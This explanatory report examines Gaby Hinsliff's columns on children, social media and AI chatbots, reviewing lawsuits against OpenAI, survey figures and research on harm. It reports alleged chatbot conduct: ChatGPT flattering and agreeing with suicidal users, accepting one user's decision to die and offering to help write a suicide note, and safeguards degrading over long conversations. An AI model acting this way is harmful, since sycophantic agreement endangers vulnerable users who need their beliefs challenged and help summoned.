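# Gaby Hinsliff on children, AI chatbots and companions, and online safety

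## Who is Gaby Hinsliff, and what had she argued about phones and social media?

Gaby Hinsliff (born 1971) is an English journalist who writes on politics and family life for the Guardian. She started at the Grimsby Evening Telegraph in 1994, moved to the Daily Mail, where she covered health before politics, and joined the Observer in 2000. In December 2004 she became its political editor, the youngest on any national newspaper at the time. She resigned in 2009, partly to spend more time with her husband and son, and her book *Half a Wife* (2012) argues for sharing domestic work regardless of sex. She has been a Guardian columnist since September 2014. She occasionally writes about technology. The journalist directory entry *Gaby Hinsliff* covers 24 of her pieces from April to August 2026; two are about children and technology, and most of the rest are about Westminster.

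In *Would you entrust a child's life to a chatbot*, Hinsliff wrote about bereaved families who are suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and about teenagers in England and Wales who ask chatbots for advice on their mental health. She had set out her position on phones and social media years earlier, in a February 2019 column.

### Chatbots, companions and flattery

An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers typed or spoken messages in human-like language. Vaishnavi J, a specialist in youth safety, says in the Family Online Safety Institute interview *A Conversation with Vaishnavi J on Chatbots* that chatbots appeal to children because they can feel like an "endlessly patient" playmate, always available and willing to go along with any idea.

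A companion app is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Character.AI or Replika. The line between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots is blurry, since a lonely fifteen-year-old can use a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant too. Organisations that advise parents differ in how much this concerns them. Parent Zone's *AI chatbots* (2026) opens with a child saying goodnight to a chatbot instead of a parent, asks whether parents should worry, and answers "not necessarily". New Zealand's Classification Office is more concerned. Its *Children and Chatbots* warns that chatbots can make young people feel understood without offering real care, and that lonely or vulnerable users may become attached in ways that affect their other relationships.

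Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Developers tune their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so the tuning rewards agreement. This is a nuisance for someone who wants help with a cover letter, but it is more serious for a teenager who is convinced that nobody would miss them and needs that belief challenged.

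None of this was yet a concern in 2019, when the worry was about what other people posted on social media and which content the platforms' software showed children.

### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in November 2017, after viewing material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father, Ian Russell, began to speak publicly about her death in January 2019, and the press and ministers began asking what Instagram had been showing teenagers. In *What can we do about internet “misuse”?*, the doctors Hearfield and Collier (2019) reported his belief that graphic images on the platform had triggered her death "in part", but much of the public argument treated him as having blamed Instagram alone.

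An inquest did not rule on the case until September 2022. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, but did not say how much it contributed relative to her depression.

Ian Russell went on to campaign for safer platforms, but he did not support keeping children off them. UnHerd quotes him calling an outright prohibition "naive" because it would "punish children for the failures of technology companies". When Keir Starmer's government announced in June 2026 that it would ban children under 16 from holding accounts on listed social media platforms, Russell accused the prime minister of political opportunism. Gilland (2026) recounts this with approval in *Starmer’s social-media ban will do huge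 harm to young people*, written for Spiked, a magazine hostile to the ban from the start. But she wants children to have more freedom, while Russell wants the companies to make better products.

### "Don't blame it all on Instagram"

Hinsliff's column appeared in the Guardian in the first weeks of that public argument, under the headline "Yes, children are in distress. But don't blame it all on Instagram". It also circulated as *Blaming social media for child angst* (Hinsliff, 2019), and it told readers that the online explanation was "only half the picture". Both headlines still leave Instagram with a good deal of the blame.

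She began with parents. A nap or a box of raisins can relieve a toddler's misery, she wrote, but an older child's unhappiness is far more frightening, and adults thrash around for answers, terrified that there might not be any. This gives parents a motive to blame phones, because if they badly need an explanation, they will be drawn to one with an obvious remedy. They can take away a phone, but they can't undo a divorce or a bereavement. According to the standfirst, it is "tempting to look for online causes", but in many cases "the problem is real life".

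Hinsliff's first piece of evidence was Natasha Devon's published ranking of what was troubling young people, in which pressure from social media came seventh. Devon, a campaigner, had been the government's mental health champion for schools.

Devon's list usefully starts from young people's troubles instead of adults' fears, and it is decent evidence against treating Instagram as the main source of ordinary teenage unhappiness. But it isn't a survey with a known sample, and teenagers may be poor judges of what a feed is doing to their mood. The categories also overlap. Bullying can happen on a phone, and so can worry about one's looks, so "social media" may rank low only because its effects were counted under other names. The list is of very little help in understanding the case of Molly Russell, which had set off the debate, because it ranks problems by how often they come up and not by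 how dangerous they are. Exam stress could trouble a hundred times as many children as suicide content does, and the suicide content could still be more likely to kill someone.

Hinsliff then compared the row over Instagram with an older one about fashion magazines and eating disorders. Most people already hold a fairly sensible view of the older case. They accept that pictures of very thin models can make things worse for a girl who is already ill or close to it, and that editors can reasonably be asked to think about what they print. Few would conclude that magazines are the reason anorexia exists, or that keeping them out of the house would treat it. Similarly, Hinsliff's position on Instagram is roughly that the company should answer for what it shows to vulnerable children, but that their vulnerability still needs explaining.

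The case for holding Instagram responsible is stronger than the comparison with magazines suggests. A magazine came out monthly and was the same for every reader, whereas Instagram's software selects images for each user based on what that user has already looked at. A girl who lingers on pictures of self-harm can expect to see more of them, so the platform can deepen an existing illness in a way that a magazine editor could not.

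### Which way does the cause run?

Hinsliff then said in the column that cause and effect remained unsettled. If researchers find that teenagers who spend more time on social media are more often depressed, social media may be depressing them. It could also be reverse causation, in which distress comes first and leads children to the technology. For example, a girl who has stopped seeing her friends might spend her free evenings scrolling.

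A third possibility is that something else causes both, and Hinsliff pointed to adverse childhood experiences. Researchers use this term for abuse, neglect and serious trouble at home, such as domestic violence or a parent's addiction. These experiences have nothing to do with phones and are strongly associated with later mental illness.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Of 1,000 teenagers, 200 have had a childhood of that kind. Half of those 200 are depressed and 60% are heavy users of social media, compared with 10% and 20% of the other 800. Social media does no harm in this example, so within each group heavy users are no more likely to be depressed than anyone else. Across all 1,000, though, about 27% of heavy users are depressed, against about 14% of the rest. A newspaper could truthfully report that heavy users are nearly twice as likely to be depressed, but a parent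 who confiscated a phone because of that report would not lower their child's risk of depression.

Real data might look different, and a bad childhood and Instagram don't have to be competing explanations. Children who have had bad childhoods may be the ones Instagram hurts most. If so, the two causes multiply each other's effects, and it is a mistake to ask which is "really" to blame. Hinsliff's fashion-magazine comparison is compatible with this, but the standfirst more or less rules it out by contrasting "real life" with "online causes".

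Her caution about the direction of cause still seems justified, since the question remains disputed. In a September 2024 editorial, The Guardian (2024) noted that Lord Darzi, the surgeon who had just reviewed the National Health Service for the government, could not say whether social media was a cause or a consequence of depression. Zuckerman, in *The social network in the dock*, regards the case that platforms cause addiction and harm as "far from proven", while a chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations.

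### Waiting for care

Hinsliff added that whatever had made a child ill, the child then had to find treatment, and some were waiting up to 18 months for it. This is the most political part of the column, and it doesn't depend on whether Instagram was to blame. A fourteen-year-old referred at the start of one school year could still be waiting in the middle of the next. A government that focuses on denouncing an American company can also avoid talking about its own clinics, which it controls.

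The same point turned out to apply to AI chatbots, though Hinsliff could not have known that in 2019. The University of Oxford's *What should we do about chatbots* (2025) considers why many teenagers seem to find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a human therapist, and the first reason it gives is that chatbots have no waiting lists. It adds that patients cannot exhaust a chatbot's patience, and need not worry that it has other clients or might cancel for something more important. Better-funded clinics would not address those other reasons, but waiting lists result from a shortage of care, which Hinsliff had already identified in her 2019 column.

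### Did her view harden?

Two pieces from the summer of 2026 can be compared, though this report relies on the summaries of them in *Gaby Hinsliff*. In June she interviewed Beeban Kidron, a film director turned campaigner for children's safety online, who wants technology companies regulated like tobacco companies. Kidron criticised successive British governments for deferring to Silicon Valley and called for safety by design, meaning companies should build protection into a product before children get hold of it. The headline was a question about why anyone would put "a toxic product into the hands of a young child". These are Kidron's opinions. Hinsliff may share some of them, since she gave them a long and prominent hearing, but the interview doesn't show that she agrees with them all.

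The July piece is a better guide because it is her own argument. It discussed Meta's smartglasses, which let a wearer film children without anyone noticing, at a time when AI tools can turn a stolen photograph into abusive imagery. Meta held that individual users were responsible, but nurseries and schools had begun to restrict the glasses anyway. Hinsliff considered possible responses, including stronger privacy law, clearer recording signals, making manufacturers liable, and requiring official approval before products that could cause social harm go on sale. She concluded that real safety depends on companies designing out the risks they can foresee.

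That is firmer than anything in her 2019 argument, where she acknowledged platforms' responsibility but her main point was about everything else. Here, their responsibility is her conclusion. The headline on her chatbot column, which refers to "every day that we fail to regulate AI", expresses the same impatience.

One can be strict with Meta about smartglasses and still think that Instagram explains only part of an epidemic of distress, so it would be a mistake to infer that Hinsliff had changed her mind about why children are unhappy. With smartglasses, the cause of the harm is clear. A child whom a stranger films in a playground did not seek out the technology because she was sad, and nobody needs a long-term study to establish where the harm came from.

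Her columns on other subjects that year suggest that she still approached issues as she had before. In a May column about MPs who drink too much, she treated the drinking as a symptom of late votes, long hours and backbenchers having too little to do, and warned a new MP not to condemn it before understanding it. In June, when politicians on the right blamed anti-racism for a series of killings, she objected that inquiries were still examining failures in mental health care, and argued that the professionals who make such difficult judgments needed better training and support.

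## What does she say about children who confide in chatbots?

Hinsliff gives her views on children who confide in chatbots mainly in one Guardian column, published in December 2025.

### From a death in Texas to a failure to regulate

She opened with Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas who spent his last night in his car, exchanging messages with ChatGPT. Over several months he had come to see it as a confidant. The chatbot called him "brother" in the reply she quoted and accepted his decision without arguing. His family found the messages only after his death.

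Hinsliff pointed out that Shamblin had been exchanging messages "not with a friend, or even a reassuring stranger". Most people, even strangers, would respond to such a message by pleading with the sender or calling for help, but a chatbot tuned to please may go along with him. The news-summary site Briefly lists among Hinsliff's points parents' fear that chatbots confirm whatever their users want.

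She then turned to Britain, citing research published that day by the Youth Endowment Fund, a non-profit organisation. One in four 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales said they had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health. Without that figure, British readers could have seen Shamblin's death as terrible but remote.

The political conclusion, that we entrust children's lives to chatbots "every day that we fail to regulate AI", is in the headline, which an editor may have written. The complaint had some basis in law. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services assess and reduce risks to users, covered only some chatbots, as the law firm CMS explained that month in *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy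 relationships with these tools.

Hinsliff's argument is weakest where she moves from one young man to a quarter of all teenagers. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to sleep before an exam is asking for mental health advice, but isn't entrusting it with their life. The headline is fair only if ordinary use at least sometimes turns into the kind of dependence that Shamblin's parents describe. The other lawsuit Hinsliff cited, over the death of a schoolboy, is better evidence that it does.

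### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, from California, was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, but the conversations became friendlier and he began to talk about his life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the family's claim that the chatbot eventually moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". Hinsliff reported the allegation that ChatGPT at one point offered to help him write a suicide note.

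The Raines' lawyer, Ali Moghaddas, wrote in the complaint that the death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices", a phrase the Daily Journal (2025) quoted in *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*. The family does not claim that the software malfunctioned. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government reported that they say the company could detect dangerous exchanges, direct users to help and flag messages for human review, and that it already blocked people who asked for copyrighted material.

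The copyright comparison makes the company look callous, but a child's despair is harder to handle than a request for copyrighted text. A chatbot can recognise a request for the full text of a novel from a single message. A boy's despair may emerge over weeks, mixed up with homework and jokes, and abruptly cutting him off could also do harm. This objection is less persuasive when someone has said they intend to die, and it doesn't excuse failing to bring in a human being.

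OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court. It argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (New Statesman, 2025). OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

This is similar to the point Hinsliff made about reverse causation and Instagram in 2019. If OpenAI has described the chats accurately, ChatGPT did not create Adam's suicidal thoughts, but it might still have made them worse or made him less likely to tell his parents about them. Hinsliff's earlier comparison with fashion magazines allowed for this. A history of suicidal thinking also makes how the chatbot responded more important, because safeguards exist for users like him.

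### Zane Shamblin, who was not a child

Christopher and Alicia Shamblin sued in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Of the first eight coordinated suits, only theirs alleged a breach of California's manslaughter statute, according to a memorandum by the families' lawyers in the file of San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Because the suit is civil, that allegation is a way of proving negligence, not a criminal charge.

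OpenAI's main legal argument across this group of cases is that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would put it outside product liability law, as Focal News explains in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI could win this argument without proving anything about what its chatbot did to Zane Shamblin.

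Hinsliff gave his age in her opening lines, so she did not mislead anyone. But her column begins with the death of an adult, though its headline is about "a child's life", and his case supports some of its conclusions much better than others. His case does not directly support an age limit, since he would have passed any age check, and he could not have come under parental controls.

A fourteen-year-old is plausibly more vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery than a university student, but this doesn't follow automatically. A fourteen-year-old usually lives with adults who may notice that something is wrong, whereas Shamblin was alone in a car. If age were the main source of the danger, one would also expect most of the early lawsuits to be about children. Only two of the eight suits listed in the lawyers' memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court file involve minors: Adam Raine and Amaurie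 Lacey, who was 17. The others concern people in their twenties, thirties and forties. The list can't show who is at greater risk, because far more adults than children use ChatGPT, but it does show that the families are complaining about the product and not only about children's access to it.

Shamblin's case therefore fits Hinsliff's view in her smartglasses column that companies should design out foreseeable risks. If ChatGPT responds badly to a suicidal person, OpenAI needs to fix that for users of every age. The death of Amaurie Lacey, whose father sued on the same day as the Shamblins, would have been a better example for a column about children.

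### How a long conversation can wear down a safeguard

Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI published a blog post about helping people in crisis on the day the Raines filed their suit. In the post, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation goes on. It said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to die, but might give an answer that breaks the company's rules after many messages over a long period.

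Part of the reason is probably that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. In the first few messages, little in the conversation counteracts its training to recommend a helpline. Two hundred messages later, the conversation contains days of confidences and private jokes, and another warm, agreeable reply follows from it more naturally than a sudden change of tone.

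Sycophancy makes this worse because the agreement accumulates. Suppose a boy writes on Monday that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot tells him that his feelings make sense. On Tuesday, the chatbot generates its next reply from text that includes that answer. Each reply might not look alarming by itself, so a filter that checks messages one at a time could pass both. The families' lawyers say the features that fostered dependence included "heightened sycophancy", round-the-clock availability and a memory that stored intimate details.

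OpenAI had already admitted to a problem with flattery. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made the model too agreeable, which OpenAI attributed to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. That update can't account for either death, because Adam Raine died about two weeks before its release and Zane Shamblin died almost three months after its withdrawal. The families therefore have to show that GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable without that update.

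Long conversations with chatbots may also do harm by replacing other people. A paediatrician named Nagata told OPB, in *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), that teenagers who talk only to computers that agree with them don't learn to negotiate differences or read body language. The more immediate harm to a teenager in danger is that fewer people are in a position to notice.

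### What OpenAI changed

Hinsliff wrote that OpenAI had announced new safeguards, including possibly alerting families when a child's conversation becomes alarming. The company introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. These let parents limit what ChatGPT tells a teenager about body image, dieting, sexuality or risky activities, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*. OpenAI also announced new procedures for escalating conversations about self-harm.

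OpenAI had also tried to address the chatbot's manner. GPT-5, launched that August, had a flatter tone, and some users hated it. Within 24 hours, their protests had pushed the company to partly restore the earlier model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights treats this as a basic dilemma for chatbot firms, because friendliness drives both engagement and revenue. A company can add an alert for parents without annoying its other customers, but some will leave if it makes the chatbot less friendly to everyone.

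Parental controls only help if parents see a need for them. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his son Mathias, who died at 15 in April 2026, more than six months after the controls became available. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his father told reporters that the family "were not worried". According to Focal News, Habib alleges that when his son began to express suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. If a court accepts his account, the case will support Hinsliff's argument more strongly than either of the cases she cited, because it concerns a child and came after OpenAI had promised to do better.

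### What a complaint can prove

A complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit. Lawyers write it to persuade, before anyone has cross-examined a witness. If the defendant asks for early dismissal, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A ruling that lets a case proceed is therefore not a finding that a chatbot harmed anyone.

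These complaints have an advantage over most because the crucial exchanges exist in writing. OpenAI could expose any misquotation at once, so it is reasonable to believe that ChatGPT produced the lines the families quote. It is harder to know what the families left out. There could be a few appalling replies among thousands of messages, some of which urged the user to get help, which is why OpenAI insists on a full reading in the Raine case.

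Even a complete transcript would not show what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT, and a handful of deaths cannot show whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of suicides overall. The families' lawyers say it has more than 700 million weekly users. At the worldwide rate of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 people in a population that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Some of them would have confided in it shortly before they died. Lawsuits also leave out the conversations that ended with someone ringing a friend.

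Even if the cases don't prove that chatbots increase suicide, they could still show that a program a boy first opened for help with his studies can answer his suicidal thoughts in ways that would end a school counsellor's career. Hinsliff doesn't need the broader claim to argue that no company should sell children a confidant that behaves like this.

### Where the cases stand

No court had decided those questions in either case when Hinsliff wrote. In January 2026, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court in the Raine case had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. On 3 February a judge granted a petition to coordinate the Raine and Shamblin suits with ten others, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The San Francisco Superior Court's order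 shows that OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. Coordination saves a defendant from litigating the same issues in several courts, but it could delay the Raines, who had sued more than two months before the Shamblins.

By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families that day as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In October, eight state attorneys general had also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

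The families may never get a ruling on what caused the deaths. In May 2025, a judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case against the maker of the companion app Character.AI. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq.

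## Do the surveys show that chatbots harm children?

Surveys in several countries show that many teenagers talk to AI chatbots about their problems. The surveys can't establish whether this harms them, and most of the research that might do so concerns adults.

### One in four

The figure Hinsliff cited comes from an annual survey about violence. The research company Savanta ran it online with 10,835 people aged 13 to 17 between May and July 2025, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *The scale of violence affecting children* (2025). The Fund set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, and weighted the answers to match the population of England and Wales. With so many respondents, the margin of error on a result of 25% should be only about one percentage point. But a large sample can't correct for leaving out teenagers who never answer online surveys, or under-16s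 whose parents refused the required consent.

The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports that a quarter of teenagers had turned to a chatbot for help with their mental health, more than had used mental health websites or telephone helplines. According to Friedman's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), 22% of teenagers had used mental health websites, 18% chat groups or forums, and 15% apps.

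Since "advice and support" over a whole year includes one-off questions, the share who depend on a chatbot must be smaller than one in four, but the figure doesn't show how much smaller.

In the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, 38% of victims of serious violence and 44% of perpetrators had asked a chatbot for support, compared with 23% of teenagers with no such experience. Serious violence here means violence that sent the victim to a doctor or hospital. Only 5.2% of all the teenagers had been victims of it and 3.3% had committed it, so the two groups together make up at most about one in seven of those who asked a chatbot for support.

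The same survey found that 14% of teenagers had deliberately hurt themselves in the past year and 12% had thought about ending their life. These are shares of everyone surveyed, including the three-quarters who had not gone to a chatbot for support, so they do not show that chatbot use led to self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

### Why the percentages differ

Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that 23% of children who already used chatbots had sought advice from one, which is close to the previous figure only by coincidence. Chatbot users made up 64% of the sample, so the 23% comes to about 15% of all the children surveyed. It also covers advice of any kind, including what to wear.

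*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 children in Australia for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. One in five of those who had used a chatbot, or about 16% of all the children, had asked it about their mental health or wellbeing. Among users, the rate was 24% at ages 16 and 17 but 16% at ages 10 to 12, so a survey that starts at age 10 will tend to find a lower rate than one that starts at 13.

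The American figures come from the research organisation RAND, whose *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The survey dates from November 2025, according to McBain, Cantor and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026).

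| Survey | Ages and place | What it counted | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Endowment Fund | 13–17, England and Wales | Mental health advice or support | 25% |
| Internet Matters | 9–17, UK | Advice of any kind | about 15% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 10–17, Australia | Mental health or wellbeing advice | about 16% |
| RAND | 12–21, United States | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

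Use also seems to be rising quickly. RAND's figure was 13.1% in a similar survey nine months earlier. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* describes that earlier survey, which asked only about feeling sad, angry or nervous. The addition of "stressed" in the later survey may explain a little of the increase.

The earlier American survey is also a reason to be careful with the British number. According to Friedman, the rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. If each year of age carries about equal weight, the rate among those aged 12 to 17 was roughly 7%, less than a third of what the Youth Endowment Fund found a few months later. British teenagers may be keener on chatbots, but the American result could also be lower because the researchers used panels recruited by random sampling and tied their question to particular feelings.

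The gap is far wider for companion apps. Only 8% of the Australian children had ever used one, whereas *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an "AI companion". The two countries can hardly differ that much. Herbert and colleagues sorted products by how companies market them, so they did not count confiding in ChatGPT as using a companion. Half of the children who had used general-purpose chatbots had used them for something personal or social. A survey that counts some of that use as companionship will get a much higher number and come closer to measuring what worries Hinsliff.

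### What children report going wrong

The Australian survey comes closest to measuring harm, because it asked children about bad experiences. Of those who had used a chatbot, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common was a chatbot trying to control them in some way (13%), and 6% said one had given them harmful advice. Chatbots had made 47% feel something negative, such as worried or hopeless, and 85% feel something positive, by the children's own account.

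These answers are worth taking seriously, since 6% of users is a lot of children. But they record what children encountered, not how it affected them. They may also miss the danger that the lawsuits describe, because a child will probably remember cruel or obscene replies as bad but might count sycophantic ones as positive.

Internet Matters found that 12% of the children who used chatbots said they did so because they had no one else to talk to, which is worrying whether or not chatbots do any harm. The figure was 23% among children with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help.

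### Distress can come first

Reverse causation, which Hinsliff raised about Instagram in 2019, is just as possible with chatbots.

In an invented example, a school has 500 pupils, 100 of whom are distressed in September. No pupil uses a chatbot yet. By January, 40 of the distressed pupils have started confiding in one, and so have 40 of the other 400. The chatbot has no effect, and the same 100 pupils are still distressed. A researcher visiting in January will find that half of the 80 chatbot users are distressed, compared with 60 of the 420 non-users, or 14%.

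The chatbot could even be helping. If it had helped ten of the distressed users recover, 38% of users would still be distressed in January, and the chatbot would look harmful compared with the 14%. The researcher could avoid this mistake by also visiting in September and comparing pupils who started in the same state.

There is good evidence that distressed children seek out chatbots. In Australia, 39% of chatbot users with a diagnosed mental health condition had asked for mental health advice, about twice the rate among all users. *I am here for you* (2025) finds that friend-like chatbots appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes research in which loneliness and low mood prompted Danish high-school students to use chatbots for support.

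Long waits for care probably add to this. In the Youth Endowment Fund survey, more than half of the teenagers with a diagnosed condition were getting no professional support, and about half of those were on a waiting list. The Fund also reports that referrals to children's mental health services have more than doubled since 2016/17, and that only 46% of the children referred in 2023/24 received help. Friedman quotes the Fund's finding that online help is "disproportionately accessed" by teenagers without in-person professional care.

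This explains some of the chatbot use, but it also makes harm harder to study. A depressed teenager who waits a year for treatment may well get worse in that time. If she talks to ChatGPT while she waits, a researcher could blame the chatbot for a decline caused by the wait. Shorter waits would not help everyone, though, since 36% of the untreated teenagers with a diagnosis were not waiting for treatment.

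### Following people over time

The most relevant study of this kind measured the mental health and chatbot dependence of 3,843 adolescents twice. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, anxiety and depression at the first measurement predicted dependence at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape partly explained the link, which suggests that the adolescents were using chatbots to cope.

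That is a single study of teenagers in China, and chatbots have since become better companions. But Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and also found that symptoms lead to heavier use more consistently than use leads to symptoms. They still think each may affect the other, with a chatbot reinforcing the beliefs or isolation that drew a teenager to it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured use and symptoms at the same time, as the January researcher did.

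Their review also reports that research on social media and other digital media links poor mental health to compulsive use, perhaps more closely than to the amount of use or its content. Compulsive use may not be the cause, since unhappy people may be more prone to it. Still, the finding suggests that hours of use and the number of children who have ever tried a chatbot are poor measures of harm. The purpose of chatbot use also seems to matter. Nagata and colleagues found associations with poor mental health mainly where people used chatbots for emotional or social needs, and seldom where they used them for learning.

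The best recent evidence for harm comes from companion apps. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end. But heavy users tended to stay heavy users, and those who were still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. These indirect links were small. A person whose early use was one standard deviation above average (heavier than about five-sixths of users) would be expected to have later wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation lower.

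This study can't quite establish that chatbots crowd out friends, though the idea is plausible. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Somebody who fell out with her friends that spring would report less company, lower wellbeing and more time on Character.AI, even if the app had caused none of it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) had already suggested two explanations for a similar pattern. People may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of each other, or unhappy people may seek chatbots out and use them more.

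Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study with a stronger comparison. Researchers examined the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before they first mentioned the app to a year after. The users' later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. This is a reason for concern, but events in people's lives can affect when they start using Replika. Some will have downloaded it the week a relationship ended, and matching them with others on the basis of earlier posts can't fully account for that.

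### What experiments have found

An experiment gets round the problem by assigning people to groups at random, which spreads unhappy people across them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice for four weeks, in personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

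In the same trial, however, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, that could explain why worse outcomes were linked to chosen use but not to the assigned conditions. But the trial compared ways of using a chatbot and did not assign anyone to use it heavily, so heavy use could still do harm.

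A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people who used no chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, and it lasted only three weeks, whereas Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin used ChatGPT for months.

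Neither trial could have detected a rare harm such as suicide either. At the worldwide suicide rate, a group of 981 people would have fewer than 0.01 expected suicides in four weeks. Even if a chatbot tripled the risk, the researchers would almost certainly see no deaths. The trials' reassuring average results therefore don't contradict the bereaved families' allegations.

Some chatbots do help people in distress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged between 15 and 39. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 of a standard deviation, which left a typical user less distressed than about 64% of the comparison group. The effect on depression was somewhat larger.

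These programs were built to improve health, and many participants were well past school age. The most reliable results came from systems that choose from prewritten replies, which leaves little room for a conversation to drift into flattery. Feng and colleagues found the evidence promising but inconclusive for chatbots that generate new replies, such as ChatGPT.

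## Should the law set age limits or put duties on AI firms?

Hinsliff argues that Britain should not leave AI companies to write their own rules, but it is unclear which rules she wants instead. DevX's *Calls Grow to Regulate AI Chatbots* quotes her as asking, "isn't it obvious that market forces must not set the rules?" Neither DevX nor Briefly's digest of the column says that she proposes a minimum age, a particular duty on firms or a change to the Online Safety Act. DevX also discusses age checks, safety audits and incident reporting, but does not present them as her proposals.

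Her smartglasses column is a better guide, because it concludes that companies should design out the risks they can foresee. That suggests she would favour duties on firms, though she could also want an age limit. Her view of the under-16 ban is unclear. The journalist directory's list of her work from April to August 2026 includes no piece mainly about the ban, and starts too late to show whether she wrote about the Grok image scandal in January.

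### How the Online Safety Act works

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services and search services to assess and reduce risks. User-to-user services let people share messages, images or other material with each other, and search services search more than one website or database. The Act also covers services that publish pornography.

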